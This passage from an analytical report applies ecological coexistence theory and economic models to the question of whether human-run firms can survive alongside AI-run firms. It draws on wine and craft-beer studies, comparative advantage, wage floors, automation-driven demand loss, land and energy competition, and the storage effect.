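Advertising by the mass producers had the opposite effect. Swaminathan estimates that an extra 10 cents of advertising per gallon, roughly a third of average spending, was associated with about a third fewer farm winery foundings and a death rate about 17% higher, though the evidence for the effect on deaths is weak. He suggests that mass producers used advertising to create an image of quality, which let them sell to both parts of the market. He expected extra brands to hurt farm wineries too. They did reduce foundings, but farm wineries died less often when the mass producers had more brands.

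The farm wineries were also less likely to fail when they fit the image of a farm winery. The death rate was lowest at a capacity of around 23,000 gallons, and about a fifth higher at 100,000 gallons, the usual upper limit for the type. Owning more vineyard land also lowered the death rate. Swaminathan interprets both results as evidence that customers valued authenticity, but vineyards also gave the owners control over their grapes, so the second result may have little to do with image.

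Hardly any of the survivors were former mass producers. An older theory by Amos Hawley held that the losers in a competition move into neighbouring niches, whereas in Carroll's model they die and new kinds of firm replace them. Swaminathan found no record of a mass producer turning into a farm winery. If the same happened with AI, human-run organizations could survive as a population even if most of today's human-run firms died. The survivors would be new businesses, probably with different owners and employees.

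### Did concentration create the niches?

The number of specialist firms and the concentration of a market can rise together without one causing the other. In the rival account, called niche formation, something outside the industry creates a new kind of demand or makes a new kind of firm possible. Jacques Delacroix and Michael Solt argued in 1988 that imports had done this for the Californian wine industry by giving Americans a taste for better wine, which local firms could then supply.

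Swaminathan found that when imports were high, farm wineries died less often, as niche formation predicts, but slightly fewer opened. State laws were another outside change. Where they favoured farm wineries, about 36% more opened, and the death rate was about 43% higher. He suggests that the laws attracted more wineries than the niche could support. The effect of concentration remained after he allowed for both imports and laws, so niche formation probably isn't the whole explanation.

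*Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) reports a related objection about beer from the economist Victor Tremblay. Small brewers' ales sold for about twice the price of Budweiser, and Tremblay doubted that a 5% rise in Budweiser's price would make anyone switch to them. He thought the ales competed with imported beers instead. Carroll replied that all the breweries made the same generic product from the same ingredients, and that small firms that look unimportant at first can become serious competitors.

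If Tremblay is right that small brewers never competed much with the big ones, their success shows that a separate niche is safe. It is weaker evidence that firms can move into one when a stronger competitor arrives, as human-run firms might need to do when facing AI-run ones.

The two accounts also lead to different forecasts. If Carroll is right, a few large AI-run firms would open space at the edges of a market as a side effect of taking over its centre. If niche formation is the main cause, human-run firms would have to wait for a change in tastes or laws, which might not come.

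### The boundary can weaken

In the original model, generalists and specialists stay apart. Verhaal, Hoskins and Lundmark (2017), in *Little Fish in a Big Pond*, followed 289 craft breweries over 11 years and found that they increasingly entered the mainstream market. Big brewers' imitations had helped by introducing ordinary drinkers to the taste of craft beer. An earlier version of the study (Verhaal, Hoskins and Lundmark, 2015), which covered 315 firms in 50 regional markets, described this move as specialists returning to the generalists' space. In the 2017 study, breweries grew more if they emphasized their local roots or offered many different beers.

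Generalists can cross the boundary too. Pozner, DeSoucey and Sikavica (2015), in *Bottle Revolution*, describe Blue Moon, a popular beer whose packaging and website did not mention its owner, MillerCoors. Goose Island, a Chicago brewery, sold 58% of itself to Anheuser-Busch in 2011, and its label did not mention the new owner either. Many drinkers didn't seem to mind. Pozner and colleagues suggest that a movement's first customers care about the producer and watch for impostors, while those who arrive as it becomes popular mostly want a tastier beer and are less likely to notice or punish an impostor. They planned to test this hypothesis with online beer reviews.

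They base it partly on organic farming, which Sikavica and Pozner (2013) had studied. Early buyers of organic food wanted it to come from small farms and opposed industrial agriculture. Later buyers wanted food without pesticides, which large farms could supply by converting part of their land. The organic label had little to do with a farm's size or ownership, so it could not keep large farms out.

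Even a successful niche can be small. Pozner and colleagues count over 2,400 American craft breweries in 2013, up from 8 in 1980, but together they sold only about 6.5% of the country's beer. More recently, craft beer has been losing ground. According to the Brewers Association's *Green Shoots*, its volume fell by 10% in places that serve food, where all beer fell by 8%, and by 9% in bars, where all beer fell by 6%. Brewpubs, which brew beer and serve it on the same premises, lost only 2% in 2025. Their loss might be smaller because customers can see who makes the beer, though people also go to brewpubs for a meal or an evening out.

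### Can one AI system serve both centre and edge?

None of these studies concerns AI-run firms, so applying the model to them is an inference. The first requirement, varied tastes, seems likely to hold, since buying from AI-run firms won't make people want the same things. If many of these firms depend on the same few AI models, their products may become more alike, as mass-market beers did, and leave more customers dissatisfied.

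Economies of scale are harder to judge. Training an AI model costs an enormous amount and serving one more customer costs little, which favours large firms. But the developer pays for the training, so a company that rents the model may have low fixed costs, like the AI-run law practice in the previous section that could survive on a tenth of its human-run competitor's sales. In that case, small AI-run specialists could enter the edges of the market at least as easily as human-run ones. Carroll's model explains why small firms survive alongside large ones, but it doesn't imply that people will run the small firms.

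The greatest difficulty is that generalists may no longer find the edges expensive to serve. A brewery that makes a thousand barrels of an unusual beer has to interrupt production of its usual one. An AI-run legal service might need only slightly more computing to draft an unusual contract than a common one. If so, a single system could sell standard contracts to most customers and customized ones to the rest. In the earlier example, the surviving generalist could cover the whole range from 0 to 100 and leave no customers for anyone else.

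The protection would probably last longer for physical goods. Swaminathan cites an estimate that a winery producing 3 million cases has a unit cost 41% as high as one producing 5,000 cases. Much of that gap comes from tanks, barrels and bottling lines, which an AI-run firm also needs. A large AI-run winery would therefore still have reason to avoid tiny batches. But a small AI-run winery would have roughly the same equipment costs as a small human-run one and could compete for the same customers.

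Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan (2002), in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, distinguish four mechanisms that can divide a market: the firms' location in the range of tastes, customization, hostility to mass production, and the wish to display status. Cheap customization by AI systems threatens the first two. The other two depend on how customers feel about the producer, and a more capable AI system cannot change those feelings just by making a better product.

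### Paying for a person

Experiments can partly answer whether customers will pay more for the same product because a person made it. In six experiments with 2,965 participants, published in 2023, Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that people valued art less when told that AI had made it, even if they considered it indistinguishable from human-made art. A 2021 study by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly for products with symbolic value, such as those that express the buyer's personality.

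These results suggest that the preference is real but stronger for some services than others, so it should help a portrait painter more than a payroll service. Both papers predate the current generation of AI systems, and people may feel differently once they use such systems every day. Neither paper shows what customers would pay year after year for a routine service.

The average premium customers would pay for a human-run firm matters less for coexistence than how much that premium varies among them. In the previous section's example, a tax return costs $60 from a human-run firm and $40 from an AI-run one. If every customer would pay up to $15 extra for the human-run firm, they all choose the AI-run one. If every customer would pay up to $25 extra, they all choose the human-run firm. A uniform premium is equalizing, like a cut in the human-run firm's costs, but one side still gets every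 customer.

Now suppose the premiums are spread evenly between $0 and $25. One customer in five would pay the extra $20, so human-run firms keep 20% of the market. They also pass the invasion test, because the first human-run firm in a market full of AI-run ones can sell to the customers who would pay the largest premiums. The variation is therefore stabilizing, but the niche depends on the cost gap. If AI-run firms cut their cost to $37, the human-run share falls to 8%, and at $35 it disappears.

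Another problem with relying on this demand is that the experiments test whether customers care who made the product, while an organization is human-run or AI-run depending on who makes its main decisions. An AI-run pottery could employ human potters and honestly sell handmade bowls. Customers who wanted only the potter's work would have no reason to avoid it, so the human-run pottery would lose its protection even though people still had jobs making bowls.

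The beer drinkers give some reason to think that control matters too, since many of them objected to corporate ownership as well as to the brewing method. But they needed a way to find out who owned a brewery. The Brewers Association's definition of a craft brewer limited production to 6 million barrels a year and ownership by other drinks companies to 25%, and in 2012 it ran a campaign to help drinkers tell "craft" from "crafty". An auditor can check production figures and shareholder registers, but would find it much harder to check whether a manager who signs every decision has actually made any of them.

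## Labour, compute and the cost gap

This report has so far treated human-run firms' costs as constant, but much of what these firms spend goes on wages, which would probably fall if AI-run firms took over a large part of the work. A human-run firm that cannot match an AI-run firm's price today might be able to match it later, once many people are looking for jobs. Economists have long argued from comparative advantage that people remain worth hiring at some wage, however capable their competitors are. Whether this protects human-run organizations depends on how low that wage is.

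### Comparative advantage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The same reasoning applies to people and AI systems.

Suppose that in one hour an AI system can prepare 12 tax returns or conduct 6 client interviews, while a person can prepare 2 returns or conduct 4 interviews. The AI system is faster at both, but it gives up 2 returns for each interview it conducts, while the person gives up only half a return. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in interviews. If a firm needs 24 interviews, the AI system would give up 48 returns to conduct them and the person would give up 12, so the firm gets 36 more returns by assigning the interviews to the person.

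This works because the AI system's time is scarce. A firm that can run as many copies as it likes will compare costs instead. If computing costs $12 an hour and an interview by the AI system costs $2, a person who conducts four interviews an hour is worth at most $8 an hour to the firm. If computing falls to $6 an hour, the person is worth at most $4. The firm would always hire the person at some wage, but someone who can earn $10 an hour elsewhere will turn that wage down.

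A comparative advantage at one step of a job may not be enough to keep people doing that step either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that it can be cheapest to assign a step to AI however large the human advantage, depending on the costs of the steps before and after it. For example, letting an AI system run through a whole sequence may be cheaper than stopping in the middle for a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep some value as "verifiers of last resort", because unchecked AI output can create legal liability, but describes the remaining human advantages as precarious.

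Comparative advantage also doesn't determine who is in charge. The person who conducts the interviews could work for an AI-run firm. Human-run firms can survive this way only if people have a comparative advantage in making the main decisions, or if firms made up of people can compete as separate firms.

### How falling wages could protect human-run firms

If human-run firms depend mainly on labour and AI-run firms mainly on computing power, each population makes its own input scarcer as it grows. Each then limits itself more than it limits its rival, which is stabilizing in Chesson's theory. This is an inference, since the economic models in this section don't use that theory.

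In the earlier tax-return example, customers bought 1,000 − 10p returns a week at a price of p dollars, and the break-even prices were $40 for AI-run firms and $60 for human-run ones. Suppose now that the human-run cost is $60 only at 400 returns a week, because each return takes two hours and preparers then earn $30 an hour. When human-run firms prepare fewer returns, preparers have fewer jobs to choose from and accept less, but nobody will work for under $17.50 an hour. Two hours at that wage cost $35. If wages rise steadily with the number of returns, the break-even price of human-run firms is

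35 + 0.0625H

where H is the number of returns they prepare each week.

Each extra human-run return lowers the market price by 10 cents and raises human-run costs by about 6 cents, so it reduces human-run firms' profit per return by about 16 cents. An extra AI-run return lowers the price by the same 10 cents but leaves preparers' wages alone. More generally, if each extra return lowers the price by b, each human-run one raises human-run costs by h, and each AI-run one raises AI-run costs by g (by making computing more expensive), the niche overlap is

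ρ = b / √((b + h)(b + g))

When h and g are both zero, the overlap is 1 and the organization with the lowest break-even price wins, as before. In the example, h is 0.0625 and g is zero, so the overlap is 0.78.

Now suppose AI-run firms have filled the market and sell 600 returns a week at $40 each. A human-run firm that enters can prepare its first returns for $35 each, so it makes a profit and others follow. They expand until rising wages bring their cost per return to $40, which happens at 80 returns a week, or about 13% of the market. But if preparers won't work for less than $22.50 an hour, the lowest human-run cost is $45 per return, and no human-run firm can enter the market at a profit.

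In general, human-run firms can grow when rare if

outside option ÷ output per worker < the price that AI-run firms set

where the outside option and the output cover the same period, and any costs besides wages are added to the left side. In the example, $17.50 divided by half a return an hour gives $35, which is below $40.

This condition does not depend on h, which measures how steeply wages fall. If the outside option stays the same, a larger h raises the largest fitness ratio that human-run firms can survive, but it raises the actual fitness ratio by the same factor, so h affects only how much of the market these firms keep. With h at 0.125, they would stop at 40 returns a week instead of 80. Falling wages therefore help human-run firms only until wages reach the outside option, so the outside option is the number to estimate.

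The outside option for workers in one industry is mostly what they could earn in another. If only tax preparation is automated, preparers can become bookkeepers or teachers, so their wages may not fall far enough to save human-run firms. If AI displaces people in many industries at once, those other jobs also pay less, which lowers the outside option. Falling wages might therefore protect human-run firms most when displacement is widespread.

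Lower wages would do less to help human-run firms compete if AI-run firms also employed many people, because the AI-run firms' costs would fall too. Lower wages would also do less for human-run firms that rent a lot of computing power, because labour would matter less to their costs and they would compete with AI-run firms for computing power.

### A model with fourteen people

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind reach the same condition using a different approach. They model an economy in which people and AI systems form firms and compete. They emphasize that the results are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, "not empirical forecasts".

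The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers score the reverse, and coordinators score 1 at both. A firm's *competence* is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, which stays low if either skill is weak. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5.

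*Coordination* measures how well members work together, and it determines how output per worker changes with the size of the firm:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

L is competence, m is the number of workers and y is their average coordination. The middle factor represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The last factor represents the difficulty of working with more colleagues. If y is below 1, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1−y) − 1 and then falls. Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their output per worker is highest in a firm of six. Coordinators score 0.97, and adding one raises the best size to about seven. If y is above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes.

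Without AI or coordinators, two balanced teams of six produce 165 units in total, while coders and writers in separate firms produce about 60. A team can therefore beat an AI system that is better than any team member working alone. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

Human and AI workers also differ in supply. There are only six coders, so firms bid up their pay. With the coordinators included, coders and writers earn 4.15 each, although they would work for 0.25. A firm can run another copy of an AI system for a computing cost of 1, so competition between AI firms pushes the price of their output down to the cost of production. In the terms used above, g is close to zero except where demand or other limits intervene.

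Firms can sell in two markets, both with a starting price of 0.3 per unit. In the *deep market*, buyers will take any finite quantity at that price. In the *niche market*, the price falls as output increases and reaches zero at 200 units, which can prevent a firm from growing to its best size.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues compare four regimes. *Minimal AGI* is at least as competent and coordinated as the average person working alone, but doesn't beat the best people at every task. *Supercompetent AI* beats everyone at both tasks, but its coordination is at most 1. *Supercooperative AI* has coordination above 1, but doesn't beat the best people at every task. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above 1.

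The table gives the outcome for one example of each. The outside option is 0.25.

| Regime | AI task skill | AI coordination | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators | People employed (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
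| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Under minimal AGI, wages fall but nobody loses a job. Under supercompetent AI, the coders and writers leave the deep market and form two human-only firms in the niche market. The coordinators work in AI-heavy firms in the deep market, where they earn more than the specialists because they make so many productive AI copies work better together.

Once AI coordination exceeds 1, one giant AI firm supplies nearly all of the deep market. Its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows, so no other firm can match its price. The niche market is too small to give an AI firm this advantage. An ASI firm supplying all of it would need fewer than four copies, so it would gain little from its ability to coordinate thousands. Two human-only firms of six survive there and supply 165 of the 187 units sold. Human-only firms coexist with AI-only ones in the ecological sense,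 but their share of the economy shrinks towards zero as the deep market grows.

The human-only firms also survive by a thin margin. Each person in a balanced team produces about 13.8 units, so at a wage equal to the outside option, a unit costs 0.25/13.8, or about 0.018. AI production in the niche market costs about 0.0195 per unit. The human-only firms would fail the invasion test if the outside option were 8% higher or if ASI became somewhat more productive. Imas and colleagues note that they don't examine human employment beyond the threshold of ASI.

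### Gradual and sudden displacement

To show how an economy gets from one regime to another, which the snapshots don't, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, equal to the computing cost of one AI copy, and follow two paths.

On the first path, the AI's skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4 while its coordination stays at 0.96. The niche market has a mixed firm, where coders and writers work alongside AI copies. At a skill of 3, the firm has about 11 members, of whom 4.58 are people (the model allows fractions). At 3.15 it employs 2.39 people, and near 3.30 it employs none. The change is gradual because an AI copy first replaces the person who adds least, and the remaining people become more useful as their skills get scarcer. Human-only firms disappeared from the niche market before this path begins.

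On the second, AI skill stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. As coordination approaches 0.85, all twelve coders and writers work in two human-only firms. At about 0.852, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms can be even if they pay workers only their outside option. Human-only firms then disappear, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero.

The AI systems in this second case are still less competent than the human teams, with a score of 4 against 5. They win because they coordinate better. At the threshold, the best AI-only firm has about 11 members and the best human-only firm has 6, and the larger firm's gains from dividing the work make up for its lower competence. A benchmark that tests one AI system at a time would not measure this improvement in coordination.

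For separate firms with one type of human worker, Imas and colleagues show that everyone has a job if

output per person ÷ outside option > output per AI copy ÷ cost of a copy

and nobody does if the inequality is reversed. Turning both sides upside down gives the invasion test above, because the cost of a copy divided by its output is the price that AI-only firms set. Falling wages explain why the collapse comes without warning in the employment figures. On the second path, pay falls from 1.14 at a coordination of 0.80 to 1 at the threshold, and everyone keeps working. Once pay cannot fall any further, the next small improvement in AI eliminates every job at once.

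The collapse is abrupt partly because the coders and writers are equally productive and have the same outside option. In a real industry, some people would accept lower pay than others, perhaps because they own their homes or enjoy the work. Human-only firms that employed them would last longer, so the number of these firms would probably fall gradually as AI improves instead of collapsing at a single level of AI ability.

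Whether displacement happens within firms or between them depends on whether firms benefit from mixing people and AI. In one example from the paper, people are good at one task and AI at the other, and both coordinate equally well, so every firm uses half of each. In another, both have the same task skills, but people coordinate much better. Adding AI copies to a human firm then makes the whole firm work worse, so firms separate into human-only and AI-only. As AI coordination improves, an economy can move from mixed firms to separate ones, and gradual job losses may then become sudden.

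The model tracks who does the work but not who makes the main decisions, so its mixed firms could be human-run or AI-run. On the first path, the population of human-run firms might survive losing all its human employees if human owners stayed in charge. It might also disappear while most of the staff were still human.

The exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to real AI systems. The figure of 0.85 comes from a particular formula and an AI skill level of 4, and it would change with different numbers. Imas and colleagues also expect that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity will prevent a single giant firm from taking over. The general result, that wages can absorb improvements in AI for a while and then stop doing so, depends much less on the details.

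### Wages below subsistence

A human-run firm passes the invasion test only if people will work for what it can pay. That amount keeps falling if computing keeps getting cheaper. In the ASI snapshot, a person in a human-only firm earns about 0.27 times the cost of one AI copy. If the cost of computing halved, the firm could pay only about 0.13 times the original cost of a copy, roughly half of what people could earn elsewhere, and it would close.

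*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes the long-run version of this using a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his model, AI can perform any human task with enough computing, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of the economy approaches zero. Restrepo assumes that every type of task is equally expensive to automate. The 2025 note drops this assumption, because walking through a cluttered room may take far more computing than solving an equation. If physical tasks need enough computing and the total supply is limited, people can keep doing them indefinitely, and labour keeps a positive share. A human-run plumbing firm might therefore be safe for longer than a human-run law firm, although the plumbers could also work for an AI-run firm.

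A wage that people cannot live on is below their outside option, but other income can raise or lower the wage they will accept. A basic income would let people refuse unpleasant work that they now have to accept, so human-run firms would have to pay more for it. But someone whose rent was already covered could also afford to run a bookshop that paid almost nothing. The human-run firms that survived this way would be the ones people wanted to work in, and they would depend on a transfer that someone else had to finance.

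### When workers are also the customers

So far, we have assumed that demand stays the same when wages fall. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) examine what happens if the people who lose their wages are also the customers.

In their model, several identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. A person does a task for a wage w, and AI does it for a cost c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the products of this group of firms, and people who lose their jobs replace a fraction η of their lost pay. Each automated task therefore saves the firm w − c but reduces total spending by λ(1−η)w. With N firms, only one Nth of that loss falls on the firm that automated the task, and its competitors bear the rest. Firms automate if N is larger than

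N* = λ(1−η)w / (w − c)

Suppose AI does a task for 80% of the wage, workers spend 90% of their income on these firms' products, and laid-off workers replace 10% of their lost pay. Automating a task then saves 20% of a wage but reduces total sales by 81% of a wage. With four firms, a firm that automates a task loses just over 20% of a wage in its own sales, so none automates. With five, it loses about 16%, so all of them automate. Each then loses sales from the others' layoffs as well as its own, and all earn lower profits than if none had automated.

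The threshold N* hardly matters when AI is cheap. If AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income on these products and replace 30% of any lost pay, N* is 0.5, and every market has more firms than that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, with these values and many firms, each firm automates twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate in this model too. In the first example, if wages fell until AI cost 90% of the wage, the threshold would rise from about 4 firms to about 8. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution", since firms stop replacing people only when wages are little higher than the cost of AI. The same criticism applies to coexistence through low wages, because human-run firms could survive by hiring people who can afford to buy very little.

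Lower spending doesn't necessarily drive out human-run firms. In the tax-return example, suppose layoffs reduce demand to 700 − 10p. At $40, customers now buy 300 returns instead of 600. Human-run firms can still prepare 80 of them at or below that price, so the entire drop of 300 comes from the AI-run firms' sales. Human-run firms are at greater risk if they rely on customers who pay extra for a human producer and those customers lose their income.

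The size of the effect also depends on where profits and wages are spent. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), which models a local economy, finds that owners' spending changes the strength of the feedback but does not normally remove it. Rapid re-employment nearby can remove it, but jobs in another region do not help, because the workers' spending moves there too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if people find new work as fast as AI displaces them, the effect may be too small to detect. The firms in their model are identical, so it shows how competition can shrink the market for all of them, but not which kind of firm would remain.

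### Land and energy

Labour and computing power are separate inputs, but both depend on land and energy. People need farmland, housing and heating, while computing needs electricity and sites for data centres and power plants. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy, they raise people's cost of living and therefore the lowest wage they can live on.

The effect of a rise in the price of a shared input on the invasion test depends on which side uses more of that input per unit of output. In the tax-return example, suppose that land and energy account for $10 of the lowest human-run cost of $35, mostly through preparers' rent and food, and for $4 of the AI-run cost of $40. If the price of land and energy rises by 50%, the costs become $40 and $42, and human-run firms can still enter. If the price doubles, the costs become $45 and $44, and human-run firms cannot enter. If AI-run firms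 used more land and energy per return than human-run firms, the same price rise would help human-run firms compete.

In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay written with the AI system Claude, Bardi applies Gause's experiments to competition for land. He expects AI systems to run on solar power, so their panels would compete with farms for space. In the extreme case, panels would cover the Earth and nothing living could survive. But he thinks the conflict will pass. Trees usually outcompete grass for light, but grass survives above the treeline, where it is too cold for trees. Bardi looks for a similar boundary between people and AI.

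Bardi thinks people could survive partly because solar panels do best in deserts, where few people have traditionally lived, and worse in cloudy forests, monsoon valleys and the far north. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. He also expects AI systems to move into space, where a panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. AI systems would still need minerals, but could get many of them from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids. People would keep the temperate and polar regions, but Bardi expects them to have fewer minerals, probably less advanced technology, a smaller population and much less influence.

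Bardi's treeline analogy depends on AI systems leaving usable land alone because better places exist. Trees can't grow above the treeline, but Bardi accepts that a solar panel in a cloudy valley still produces electricity. A firm would cover the valley with panels if the electricity were worth more than the crops. Power from space would prevent this only if it became so cheap and plentiful that panels in the valley no longer earned enough to cover the cost of the land. Bardi compares the sunlight in the two places but doesn't estimate the cost of launching and maintaining the equipment.

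Even if he is right about where AI systems eventually go, the timing also matters. If a human-run firm's employees can't afford for ten years to live near it, the firm will probably close before land becomes cheap again.

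## Fluctuations, separate places and regulation

In this report so far, human-run firms have needed different customers or inputs to survive. But competitors can also coexist while limited by the same resource, if conditions favour each of them at different times or in different places, or if a predator attacks whichever is more common. The ecological studies below don't discuss firms, so each application to firms is an inference.

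### The storage effect

In the early 1980s Chesson and Robert Warner modelled fish that compete for territories on a reef. When an adult dies, a young fish takes its place, and each species' chance of filling the place depends on how many young it produced that year. Chesson's *The stabilizing effect of a random environment* shows that the species can coexist in this "lottery" if their birth rates fluctuate but not if conditions are constant. Generations must also overlap, so that adults survive the years when their species produces few young.

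Long contracts could play the part of adult fish. Suppose human-run and AI-run firms serve the same customers, and a share d of all contracts comes up for renewal each year. Each type wins renewals in proportion to its numbers multiplied by its appeal that year. Two kinds of year are equally likely. In one, customers find human-run firms 4 times as appealing as AI-run ones, perhaps after a public failure of AI systems. In the other, human-run firms are only 0.2 times as appealing. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

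When human-run firms are rare, the number of contracts they hold changes each year by a factor of

1 − d + (d × relative appeal)

If every contract comes up each year, d is 1, and a good year and a bad year together multiply the contracts of rare human-run firms by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so they die out. If only a tenth come up, the factors are 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 in a good year and 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 in a bad one. These multiply to 1.196, so human-run firms grow when rare. AI-run firms also grow when rare, since their factors are 0.925 and 1.4, which multiply to 1.295. Both types therefore pass the invasion test, and the human-run share fluctuates around 45%.

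Contracts saved the human-run firms only because the firms' relative appeal fluctuated. If it had been a steady 0.89, which also multiplies to 0.8 over two years, they would have died out at any value of d. The fluctuations also have to be large. In each row of the table, a good year and a bad year multiply to 0.8 when all contracts come up every year.

| Relative appeal in good and bad years | Two-year growth of rare human-run firms at d = 0.1 | Human-run firms persist if |
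| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 0.2 | 1.196 | fewer than 92% of contracts come up each year |
| 1.6 and 0.5 | 1.007 | fewer than 33% come up each year |
| 1.2 and 0.67 | 0.986 | never |

Human-run firms can persist even if good years are less common than bad ones. With the original numbers and d at 0.1, one good year in four is just enough, because 1.3 × 0.92³ is 1.01, but one in five is too few. Chesson also found that a species can persist if its good periods are good enough, however strongly the other periods favour its rival. Even if human-run firms won no renewals in bad years, they would keep nine-tenths of their contracts each time, and with equal numbers of good and bad years they would persist, because 1.3 × 0.9 is above 1.

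The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* divides the mechanism into three ingredients. The competitors must respond differently to their surroundings. A competitor must face more competition in its good periods, and this increase must be smaller when the competitor is rare than when it is common. Something must also buffer the population against bad periods. The second ingredient can be seen in a market that human-run firms already hold entirely. A year in which customers prefer them brings them no growth as a group, because they can only take contracts from one another. If they were only a few firms among AI-run ones, they could grow by 30% in the same year by taking contracts from the AI-run firms.

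### Is storage just waiting for better times?

In *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure*, Johnson, Godoy and Hastings (2022) argue that the storage effect requires an interaction, meaning that the effect of competition on growth depends on how favourable conditions are. A durable stage, such as seeds or long-lived adults, is one way to produce this interaction. Many ecologists explain the storage effect by saying that a species needs such a stage to wait for a favourable year, which the paper argues is misleading.

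Their example without a durable stage is a model of plankton, in which growth equals the rate of nutrient uptake multiplied by the amount of nutrient, minus deaths. The multiplication creates the interaction, because a higher uptake rate raises growth more when nutrients are plentiful. In annual plants from a Spanish grassland, Johnson and colleagues also found an interaction between water and crowding that did not depend on a lasting store of seeds. A firm whose sales equal its appeal multiplied by the demand its rivals leave unserved might show the same interaction without long contracts.

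In the simplest case, where the species differ only in when their good years come, the storage effect disappears if any of its three ingredients is missing. A recession that hurts human-run and AI-run firms equally therefore contributes nothing to the storage effect.

Greater durability can even weaken the storage effect. In the lottery model, if two species' good years partly coincide, the rare species gets a smaller storage effect when its own adults survive better and a larger one when its rival's adults do. So longer contracts for human-run firms might help them in other ways without strengthening this mechanism. Most of these models also assume infinite populations, which cannot die out by chance, so they don't show whether a few dozen human-run firms would survive a run of bad years.

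### Twenty-five years of desert flowers

*Functional tradeoffs determine species coexistence via the storage effect* (Angert, Huxman and colleagues, 2009) measured the storage effect among winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert. From 1982 to 2007, researchers recorded germination, survival and seed production in 72 permanent plots near Tucson. Some species grow quickly after heavy rain, while others use water more efficiently and cope better with dry conditions, so they do well in different years. Seeds that stay dormant in the soil buffer each species against its bad years.

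The storage effect added 0.103 a year to the average species' growth rate when rare, enough to double its numbers in about seven years. About half of this came from differences in germination alone. In the earlier example, the $20 cost gap between human-run and AI-run tax preparers gave AI-run firms a growth advantage of 0.2 a year. A storage effect as strong as the desert's would offset about half of that advantage.

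### When AI systems fail together

A mistake by one firm's AI system would not create a good year for human-run firms generally, because that firm's customers could move to another AI-run firm. Many AI-run firms would have to fail at once. This is more likely if they rent the same model, but different models may not fail fully independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore fail less often, but when one does fail, others may be more likely to fail with it.

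Shared infrastructure can also cause shared failures. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large part of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. Few customers would change accountants over an outage that short. A failure would matter in the contract example only if it affected customers' choices for long enough to decide a year's renewals, as a hidden error in thousands of tax returns might.

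A shortage of computing power could also give human-run firms a good year, if something outside the market caused it, such as a disaster at a chip factory. They would benefit less if they rented a lot of computing power themselves.

These possibilities fit the theory imperfectly. Barabás and colleagues note that the theory assumes the statistical properties of fluctuations stay constant, as those of desert rainfall roughly do over decades. AI systems are changing much faster. If their large failures become half as frequent every few years, a calculation based on today's frequency will overestimate how long human-run firms can last. AI-run firms can also prepare for failures by keeping a second model or a few human experts in reserve.

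### The loss of human skills

Human-run firms can profit from an AI failure only if they still have people who can do the work. Idle offices and retired accountants might serve as a reserve, like seeds in the soil, but unused skills can deteriorate.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the decline. But these doctors were still performing colonoscopies, so accountants who had stopped preparing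 accounts altogether might lose more skill.

In the contract example, human-run firms grow by a factor of 1.196 over a good and a bad year. They would shrink if lost skills also cut their capacity by more than about 16% in each bad year. A human-run firm that relies on AI for its routine work could lose this buffer while keeping all its customers, and then be unable to take on extra work when AI systems fail.

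### Fluctuations that competitors cause themselves

The fluctuations in the storage effect come from outside the competitors, as with changes in the weather. In *relative nonlinearity*, the competitors cause or control the fluctuations, and variation in a shared resource hurts or helps some of them more than others.

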